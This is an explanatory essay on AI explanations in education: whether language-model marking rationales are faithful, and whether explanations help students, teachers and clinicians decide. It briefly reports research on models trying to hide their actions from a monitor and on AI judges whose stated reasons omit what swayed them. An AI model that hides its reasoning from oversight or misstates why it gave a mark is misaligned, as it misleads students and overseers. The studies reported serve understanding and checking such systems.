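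A model's written reasoning sometimes does affect its answer. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut Claude's reasoning short or put mistakes into it, and found that the effect on the answer varied a lot between tasks. On a long calculation, a model may need to write down intermediate results to get the answer. Scott Emmons and colleagues found in 2025 that models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor when a task was too hard to do without written steps.

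Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, ran a test that included marking. A model read a student's chemistry answer, filled in a checklist of six to eight true-or-false items worth set numbers of points, and gave a total. The researchers then changed some of the items and asked for the total again. In another task, the model wrote out the steps of a short computer program and predicted its output, and the researchers edited one of the steps. These are the percentages of cases in which the result followed from the written steps:

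| Model | Chemistry, before the edit | Chemistry, before and after | Program, before the edit | Program, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 2 (2 billion fitted numbers)** | 58% | 22% | 30% | 18% |
| **Llama 3.1 (70 billion)** | 70% | 64% | 60% | 43% |
| **Qwen 3 (235 billion)** | 83% | 70% | 74% | 16% |

The largest model mostly followed the edited checklist, because the total had to come from the items. On the program task, it mostly ignored the edit, apparently because it could work out the output from the code. So a model's written explanation can agree with its answer in most cases and still have little effect on it.

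Somebody can also use an explanation to predict what a model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to make yes-or-no decisions about cases such as patients and employees, and to explain them. Five other models then predicted each decision on a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is

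(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If explanations raised accuracy from 80% to 85%, the score would be 0.05 / 0.20 = 25%, because they would have removed a quarter of the errors. The actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models that had made the same decision, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information about it that an outsider could not have guessed.

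But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

### Can agreement with teachers replace reasons?

In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon defend AI marking without relying on the model's stated reasons. Their company, No More Marking, sells a system in which judges pick the better of two pieces of writing, and many such choices produce a scale. AI judges agree with human judges 82% to 83% of the time, and two humans agree about 85% of the time. When Christodoulou reviewed the biggest disagreements, she found that most were due to people pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting. The company accepts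 that nobody may ever fully understand how the AI reaches its choices.

This is good evidence that the AI ranks children's writing much as teachers do. People still make a tenth of the judgments and see every piece twice, which implies about 20 comparisons per piece. But no single comparison can explain why a child got her score.

Agreement with human marks also doesn't settle Williamson's worry that a program could match them for the wrong reasons. Ofqual's rules require a mark to take account of all the admissible evidence in an answer. Without further tests, an exam board couldn't rule out that its AI had marked only the first half of a particular answer. An AI that did this might still often agree with teachers, since a student who writes a good first half usually writes a good second half.

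In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), all the language models had similar correlations with human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't measure how harshly each model marked, which matters a lot to a student near the pass mark. Marking each essay several times and averaging the scores made them more consistent but not more valid.

### Testing the reasons for a mark

Researchers often rate a model's comments by how well they fit the essay. *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (2025), for instance, gives a rationale a high accuracy score if it matches the essay's strengths and weaknesses. A comment that fits the essay can help the student, but this kind of rating only measures whether the comment is plausible. It doesn't test whether the comment is faithful to how the model judged the essay.

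Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, planted false labels, much as the hint studies did. Six language models, all fairly old by now, chose the better of two pieces of creative writing and gave a reason. One piece was labelled as written in 1950 and the other as written in 2025. Swapping the labels changed how often the models chose the first piece by 9 to 71 percentage points, depending on the model. Their reasons mentioned the date at most 5% of the time. A marking system might respond in the same way to a student's name or an earlier mark, so a school would do better to remove such details than to check the comments for signs of their influence.

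A teacher can test a particular reason by changing one quality of the essay and having the model mark it again. If the stated reason is that poor spelling lost the essay two marks, correcting the spelling should restore about two marks. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind on a scoring system built on a language model. Average scores hardly changed until about 30% of the characters were wrong, as the designers intended, because the test was not meant to assess spelling. So if a student with a few misspellings received a comment from that system saying that spelling had lowered the score, the comment would almost certainly be false.

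A model given the mark scheme may not apply it. Williamson notes that the scheme is only part of the instructions and does not become part of the model. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a small model checked answers in health conversations against a stated criterion. The answers came in pairs, one meant to satisfy the criterion and the other to violate it, but the verdict reversed as expected in only 37.7% of pairs. Larger models would probably do better, and some of the paired answers may not have differed as intended.

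Somov and colleagues partly fixed this by having ordinary code, rather than the language model, add up the checklist. The drop after an edit then shrank to two percentage points or less for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. This would also help teachers who correct the model's mistakes, since models that did their own adding followed an edit less reliably when it corrected an error than when it introduced one.

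Code can guarantee that the total follows from the checklist, but not that the checklist accurately reflects the student's answer. *SoK* (2026), which covers law exam grading, proposes that code also check the model's quotations from the student's answer. If a quotation fails the check, it counts as a system error and the student loses no marks. The system also logs every grade. A student could then point to a passage and argue that it meets a requirement the model marked as unmet. The model's reasons might still be unfaithful, but a human examiner could decide the dispute from the student's answer.

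### Putting another model's numbers into words

Language models can also turn the output of SHAP or a similar method into sentences. Suppose the imaginary college gives one the SHAP shares for its flagged student and asks for a friendly message. An accurate message would only compare her score with the average student's, but the language model could easily write something else:

- "Your quiz marks are the main reason you may fail." SHAP divided up a score and did not identify a cause of failure.
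- "Your attendance has been falling." The early-warning system records only whether attendance is poor, not whether it is getting worse.
- "You seem to be finding the material difficult." Nothing in the data supports this.

An explanation can also mislead by leaving things out. If a system has 40 features, a readable message might include only three, and the language model might drop race or family income because mentioning them would make the message awkward.

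These mistakes are easier to catch than a false reason for an essay mark, because the college has the original numbers. A program can check that every feature in the message is in the SHAP output and that the order is right. In 2024 Alexandra Zytek and colleagues built Explingo, a system in which one language model writes such messages and another grades them for accuracy, completeness and other qualities. The messages scored well, especially when the writing model had a few good examples to follow, but grading was harder in complex fields. For a model with two features, a fixed template would be safer than a message written by a language model.

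### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine the numbers inside a language model instead of relying on what it writes. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) did this with 25 fairly small models scoring answers from a Taiwanese English test. They first used simple formulas, called probes, to predict the human mark from each model's internal numbers. The best probe for each model accounted for an average of 77% of the variation in human marks on essays and 43% on short answers.

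A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also intervened on the model's internal numbers. They took good answers and had another language model damage one quality at a time, such as grammar or vocabulary. Two trained raters correctly identified the damaged quality in all 104 cases. For each quality, the researchers computed the average difference between a scoring model's internal numbers for the original and damaged versions, which gave them a "direction" for that quality. They then added the grammar direction to the model's internal numbers while it scored an answer with damaged grammar.

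If the model judged grammar separately, adding the grammar direction should have raised the grammar score much more than adding the vocabulary direction. But the two worked about equally well. Across all comparisons, the matching direction was better by an average of only 0.007 points on scales that went up to 5 or 6. A report that gives a student 3 for grammar and 5 for vocabulary may therefore suggest separate judgments that the model did not make.

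The models were not trained to follow instructions, and most agreed only modestly with human markers, though the seven that agreed best gave the same result. They may also have learned from people to let an overall impression influence their marks for separate qualities, as human raters often do. *LLM Judges as Raters* found no clear evidence that language models do this more than trained people marking the same tests. Huang and colleagues describe how the Duolingo English Test is designed to avoid the problem. A language model's rating can affect the total score only through one named part of it, so the company can measure how much the rating contributed.

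Tracing goes further than probing because it tries to follow the steps from input to output. Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the addition, got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those accounts left out much of what the model did. Exam essays are far longer than most of those prompts. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) is about how to detect, from a model's internals, when it has committed to an answer before writing out its reasoning. If this worked for marks, an exam board could tell when a justification had come too late to affect the mark, but it still wouldn't know what had determined the mark.

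No one could yet use these methods to tell a student why her essay got 14 and not 15. To use them, the exam board would need the exact version of the model that marked her essay and access to its internal numbers, which companies with closed models rarely give. A study like Huang and colleagues' could support a different complaint, that the board gives every candidate separate marks for grammar and vocabulary when its model doesn't judge them separately. Williamson asks whether people would have to re-mark every answer if a board found one inappropriate mark and couldn't explain it. Without an explanation, the board wouldn't know which other candidates the same fault had affected.

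## Do explanations help students, teachers and other people decide better?

Suppose the imaginary college gives an adviser the reasons for each student's flag. The adviser might trust the early-warning system more, understand better how it works, or make better decisions about whom to call in. The students might also learn more. An explanation can improve one of these outcomes without improving the others. It may persuade an adviser to trust a wrong flag, and an adviser who understands a flag may still choose the wrong help. Trust is the easiest to measure, because researchers need only a questionnaire. To measure decisions, they need a right answer to compare them with, and to measure learning, they need a test.

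### Trust is easier to raise than understanding

Ooge, Kato and Verbert tested explanations on a mathematics website that recommends exercises (*Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*). They randomly divided 37 students aged 13 to 18 into three groups. One group read that the exercise matched their level, and saw an estimate of how many attempts they would need and a chart of how many their peers had needed. Another read only that the website's algorithm had calculated the recommendation, which is a placebo explanation because it contains no information. The third group got no explanation.

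After five exercises, the students with real explanations gave the website higher scores on a set of questions about its competence, honesty and transparency. But they were not significantly more likely to say that they trusted the recommendations when asked directly, or that they intended to come back. Each group had only 12 or 13 students, so the study could have missed small or moderate differences.

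In one study, a placebo explanation, which gave no real reason, made no detectable difference. But in a laboratory study of 30 people using a nutrition advice program, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues found that such empty explanations may produce about as much trust as real ones. Both studies are too small to settle the matter. A placebo group is still worth including, because without one researchers cannot tell whether people responded to what an explanation said or just to being given one.

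Students may also like having some control over a system without trusting it more. In an experiment with 76 middle and high school students, *Steering Recommendations and Visualising Its Impact* (2023) found that letting them steer the recommended exercises did not significantly change their trust. Showing them the effect of their steering raised both their trust and their perceived understanding.

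Perceived understanding is a person's own opinion of how well they understand, and it can be wrong. Having students predict which exercise the system will choose next would be a stricter test. Ratings of an explanation can also rise without any change in understanding. *Evaluation of LLM-based Explanations for a Learning Analytics Dashboard* (2025) compared a language model's explanations with a teacher's. People rated the system's performance almost one standard deviation higher with the language model's explanations, but rated their own understanding of the system about the same. The sample was small and uniform, and the teacher's explanations had faults.

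Trying out a system may teach people more than reading about it. *How Learner Control and Explainable Learning Analytics on Skill Mastery* (2024) cites research suggesting that middle school pupils understand AI models better when they change the inputs and watch what happens. In *Trust in Transparency*, Sunny (2025) had seven people apply repeatedly to a simulated lender with different details. One of them noticed that an explanation did not match what the system had done. We can't tell from this study how often this happens, because the sample was small and drawn from the researcher's neighbourhood and circle of friends. Someone who reads a single explanation of a single decision, however, has no chance to notice such a mismatch.

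### Do students learn more?

The most detailed evidence on learning comes from a program that teaches computer science students how an algorithm solves a type of logic problem. The program tracks how they use it and gives hints, such as to press the reset button less often. In *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), Conati, Barral and colleagues added a button that explained each hint.

The explanations described how the program actually worked. It had one set of rules describing behaviour typical of students who learn little and another for students who learn a lot, and each rule had a weight. It scored each set by adding up the weights of the rules that fit the student's behaviour and dividing by the set's total weight. In one example, the rules that fit had a combined weight of 432 out of 1,383 in the low-learning set, a score of 0.31, and 0 out of 376 in the high-learning set. The program therefore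 predicted low learning and chose a hint.

Conati and colleagues compared 24 students who opened at least one explanation for a hint with 17 who had no access to explanations. The students with explanations trusted the hints more, found them more helpful and were keener to have them again. But they did not report a significantly better understanding of why they had received the hints, and they did not learn significantly more. Between a test before and a test after, their scores rose on average by 49% of the marks they had missed on the first test, compared with 45% for the other students.

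Even that small difference is hard to interpret, because the researchers left out six students who had access to explanations but never opened one. They therefore compared students who chose to read explanations with a group that included people who would not have read them.

Conati and colleagues also tested whether 11 personal characteristics changed the effect of explanations on learning, and found that only conscientiousness did. Less conscientious students tended to learn more with explanations, while more conscientious students tended to learn less. This could be a real difference, but if none of the 11 characteristics mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be a 43% chance of at least one result passing the usual 5% significance threshold.

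A follow-up study, *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (Bahel, Sriram and Conati, 2024), found a much larger effect. It recruited students who scored low on both conscientiousness and enjoyment of demanding thinking. For 20 of them, the first page of the explanation opened automatically with each hint, and a message discouraged them from closing it quickly. Another 16 had to click a button to see it, and nine of them never did. The first group looked at explanations for an average of 34 seconds per hint and gained 70% of the available marks, compared with 7 seconds and 20% in the second group.

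That is a very large effect for about half a minute of extra reading per hint, and the explanations may not have caused all of it. Bahel and colleagues also made the hint itself larger and changed its colour in the version that opened automatically, so those students may have paid more attention to the hints. The two students in the other group who spent longest on the explanations learned very little. The study had no group without explanations. The group that gained 20% did far worse than the students without explanations in the earlier study, who gained 45%, although the earlier study had not selected students by personality. A larger trial could separate the effect of a prominent hint from that of an explanation.

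*Beyond recommendation acceptance* (Dai, Takami and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 276 students at a Japanese high school. Over a short holiday, students did 20 assigned mathematics problems and were asked to do 10 more that a program recommended. Three classes saw explanations, which listed the student's estimated mastery of each concept, the difficulty of each recommended problem and how much solving it should improve that mastery. Four classes got the recommendations alone. The classes with explanations improved more on a regular school test and had a better opinion of the system, but they did not solve more problems.

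This is better evidence than a laboratory study for what happens in a school, but the researchers assigned only seven whole classes. A good teacher or a lively class could account for some of the difference. There are 35 ways to choose three classes out of seven, so even if the three classes with explanations had all improved more than the other four, that result would happen by chance one time in 35.

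If the improvement is real, it may not come from understanding the recommender. The explanations also told students which concepts they had not mastered, and students could use that information without knowing how the program chose the problems. Dai and colleagues found that among students with weaker mathematics, those who viewed more recommendations improved more. This could be because they used that information or, more simply, because harder-working students view more recommendations.

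Explaining a subject is different from explaining a recommendation. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) tested recommended physics exercises that came with either AI-written hints on how to solve them or a workbook's answers and explanations. Neither version significantly changed test scores overall. The AI version raised the scores of the weakest third by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and the workbook version lowered those of the middle third by about half a standard deviation, but these subgroups were small. The result may give a school some idea of which hints help, but it doesn't show whether students benefit from knowing why a program picked an exercise.

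### Teachers accept what they understand

Studies of teachers have also mostly measured attitudes. In *The Impact of Explainable AI on Teachers’ Trust and Acceptance* (2025), Feldman-Maggor, Cukurova and colleagues showed 41 working chemistry teachers recommendations with several kinds of explanation. The better the teachers understood an explanation, the more they tended to trust the system and accept its recommendation. They understood explanations based on subject knowledge better than those based on data. For example, a chemistry teacher would probably find "this student confuses mass with number of particles" more useful than a list of similar students' results.

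Those are good reasons to write explanations in a teacher's own terms. But the relationship is a correlation, and teachers who already trusted a system may have found its explanations clearer. Accepting a recommendation is also good only when the recommendation itself is good. The university teachers in Swamy and colleagues' interviews often trusted a chart that was deliberately wrong. A chemistry teacher could similarly accept a mistaken diagnosis because the explanation describes a familiar student misconception.

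In *Beyond Scores*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately teachers judged students, as well as the teachers' opinions. They randomly assigned 21 trainee teachers to three groups of seven. All the trainees used students' answers to estimate how well the students had mastered various mathematical topics, first without help and then again with new students. The second time, one group still had no help, one saw statistics about the students and questions, and one saw those statistics and how a diagnostic model had reached its conclusions. This last group could change a student's answer to see how the model's estimate changed, or enter their own estimate to see what answers it would imply.

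| | Average fall in error, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| **No help** | 0.013 |
| **Statistics** | 0.033 |
| **Statistics and explanations** | 0.063 |

Only the fall in the group with explanations was statistically significant. But when Wei and colleagues compared the groups' improvements directly, they found no significant difference, so the result doesn't show that explanations worked better than no help. The measured differences may also be smaller than the true ones, because every group, including the one with no help, tried the full system before the second round.

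Nobody can observe mastery directly, so Wei and colleagues estimated it with a diagnostic model, using about 25 answers per student on each topic. These estimates roughly agreed with the students' results, but a fall in a trainee's error meant only that the trainee's judgements had moved closer to the model's estimates. Trainees had just seen how such a model works, so they may partly have learned to imitate it. The explanations could also confuse people, as when one trainee wondered why a student who had answered everything correctly had an estimated mastery of only 70%.

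### Greek teachers left harsh AI marks standing

Before building their system, Wei and colleagues interviewed seven experienced teachers, and six said they would challenge a result that conflicted with their own judgment. A much larger experiment shows that teachers may not do this reliably. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's work, already marked 5 out of 10, and a list showing which of the five answers were right. Some teachers saw work with four right answers, which deserved 8, and others saw work with only one, which deserved 2. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and half that an AI had. All the teachers then gave their own mark.

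These are the average distances between the teachers' marks and the right one:

| | Wrong mark from a colleague | Wrong mark from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Too harsh (5 instead of 8)** | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| **Too generous (5 instead of 2)** | 1.9 | 1.8 |

After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened the gap for harsh marks by 0.3 points, or 22% (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 0.5 points). For generous marks, the label made no detectable difference. The effect on harsh marks seemed concentrated among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or were confident with technology, though the evidence for these group differences is weaker.

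The errors that remained with either label matter more than the label itself. A mark left at 5 would have been 3 away from the correct one, and teachers who knew exactly which answers were right still ended up, on average, about half that far away. Part of this is probably anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. The experiment can't show how much, because no group marked the work without seeing a 5.

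Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the label's effect on harsh marks to teachers seeing the AI as competent. This is hard to accept because, in their own data, teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague even when the mark was harsh. The researchers also asked about ability only after the teachers had given their marks, so the ratings may be justifications after the fact.

The experiment is about deference, meaning how far people give way to a mark because of its source. None of the teachers got an explanation of the 5, so the results don't show whether one would have helped. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, an experiment registered in 2025, is designed to study explanations as well. Teachers might also defer more or less in real marking than in this task. They usually have no list of right answers, which makes errors harder to spot, but they know their students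 and may care more about the result. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, admissions officers had whole applications to read, and which of two scores they saw hardly influenced them.

### Explanations did not protect doctors from a biased model

In a 2023 study in *JAMA* by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, 457 American hospital clinicians used written case histories and chest X-rays to diagnose the cause of patients' breathing failure. For some cases they also saw an AI model's predictions. The researchers had made some of these predictions systematically biased, for example by having the model predict pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw explanations, which were coloured areas on the X-ray marking what the model had relied on.

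| | Change in accuracy from 73% without AI |
|---|---|
| **Ordinary model** | +2.9 points |
| **Ordinary model with explanations** | +4.4 points |
| **Biased model** | −11.3 points |
| **Biased model with explanations** | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the coloured areas often covered parts of the image that had nothing to do with the disease. A clinician who saw this had reason to ignore the prediction. But explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 lost points, and that gain could easily be due to chance. The clinicians worked online on written cases and may take more care with patients. Coloured areas are only one type of explanation, and many of the clinicians did not know beforehand that AI models could be biased in this way.

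This result should not count against all explanations. Researchers who could read the whole of Caruana's pneumonia model found its false link between asthma and a low risk of death. The clinicians in Jabbour's study saw one patient at a time and had to infer from a coloured patch that the model was following a bad rule. Developers looking for faults also have time and many cases to compare, which a doctor or teacher handling one case does not.

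An explanation can make wrong advice more persuasive. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer questions from a law school entrance test with an AI's help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Researchers call accepting wrong advice "overreliance".

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. People with an AI's help usually did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved choosing an answer, which include most of the decisions that schools would automate. Whether people saw explanations made no significant difference.

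Vaccaro and colleagues also found that the combination tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the task, and to lose when the AI was better. AI has improved a great deal since the experiments they reviewed, so it is now more often better than people. A teacher who reviews the marks of an AI that marks better than they do may introduce more errors than they remove, unless they can tell which marks are wrong.

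### Fewer appeals may mean fewer corrections

Explanations can also make people less willing to challenge a decision. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a court case that a judge had decided with an AI's help. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release, gives the results on seven-point scales. Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 when people were told how the AI worked, and 4.33 when they were told how it had reached its recommendation.

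The researchers see this as a way to strengthen trust in the courts, and their view has some merit. People who lose a case fairly may avoid a pointless appeal, and being treated with respect is valuable in itself. In this study, feeling respected accounted for most of the link between explanations and trust.

But whether fewer appeals are a good thing depends on who stops appealing. Take an invented group of 100 people who have lost a case, 20 of them because of a mistake:

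| | Appeals among the 20 wrongly decided | Appeals among the 80 rightly decided | Mistakes nobody appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No explanation** | 12 | 48 | 8 |
| **Explanation that reassures everyone** | 9 | 36 | 11 |
| **Explanation that exposes mistakes** | 18 | 27 | 2 |

Both explanations cut the number of appeals from 60 to 45, but one leaves more mistakes in place and the other removes most of them. A study that measures only the intention to appeal can't distinguish between them. The Dublin figures give some reason to suspect that explanations reassured people rather than helped them find mistakes. A general account of how the AI worked reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as an account of the particular case, even though a general account gives people little help in finding a mistake in their own case. The participants also only imagined a ruling, and people who have really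 lost money or custody of a child may be harder to reassure.

An exam board or university benefits from fewer appeals because each one takes staff time, so it could come to prefer explanations that calm people down, even if no one intends to mislead. To test whether its explanations help people spot mistakes, it could prepare decisions with known mistakes and show people the explanations for these alongside explanations for correct decisions. If the explanations are useful, people should challenge the wrong decisions more often than the correct ones.

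### Asking for a person's own judgment first

Some designs do reduce overreliance. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrate but keep a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice that was sometimes wrong. Some people saw its advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to choose an ingredient before seeing the advice, and could then change their choice. In two other designs, people had to wait for the advice or click to see it.

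People accepted wrong advice less often with these obstacles than when they saw the advice and explanation at once, though they still accepted some of it. They also tended to dislike the designs that helped most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding thinking, a trait Bahel and colleagues' students lacked. A school that introduces such a design should therefore expect staff complaints, which don't necessarily mean the design has failed.

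People who decide before seeing an AI's answer may also reject correct advice, and a count of overreliance misses those errors. Suppose an AI marks 90 of 100 essays correctly. A teacher who accepts every mark leaves 10 errors. A teacher who marks the essays first might correct five of those errors but keep their own wrong mark on ten essays the AI got right, leaving 15 errors. Before choosing a design, schools should count both the wrong AI marks that teachers accept and the correct ones they reject.

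Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI if they make its answers easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues showed this in 2023 with five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. When a maze was hard and the explanation made it much quicker to verify the AI's route than to find one, people caught more of the AI's mistakes. Explanations made little difference when the maze was easy enough to solve without help.

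Much of the disagreement between studies may come from differences in how well explanations help people check a system's output. A coloured patch on an X-ray or a bar chart of SHAP values describes the model, but the reader still has to work out whether the diagnosis or prediction is right. A marking program that links each lost mark to a sentence in the essay gives a teacher something to check within seconds, even if the program didn't actually reach the mark that way. The teacher should still read the whole essay sometimes, because the links can't reveal a good point that the program overlooked. A prediction that a student will fail offers nothing comparable to check, so an adviser can only look for errors in the data or circumstances that it leaves out.

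Writing tools raise the same problem for students, since most commercial ones let a user accept a whole batch of AI suggestions at once. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) reports an experiment with a stricter design, in which 65 students had to accept or reject each of eight suggestions and write a short reason every time. Another 65 did the same without giving reasons. A written reason would give a teacher evidence of what the student had understood, although students in a hurry could repeat the same reason for every suggestion.

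In marking, a teacher can decide first by marking the work before seeing the program's mark. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) points out that Ofqual's working paper recognises this as a way to avoid anchoring, and warns that people may be worse at checking marks than at marking. The paper also concedes that there is no gain in efficiency if a person properly reviews every answer.

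A department could still save some time by having staff mark only the essays near a grade boundary and a random tenth of the rest, without seeing the program's marks. If 60 of 300 essays were near a boundary, staff would mark those 60 and another 24, or 28% of the total. The random 24 would give a rough idea of how often the program and the staff disagree. The other 216 students would still have a mark that no person had reached independently, and the department would have to decide whether to tell them.
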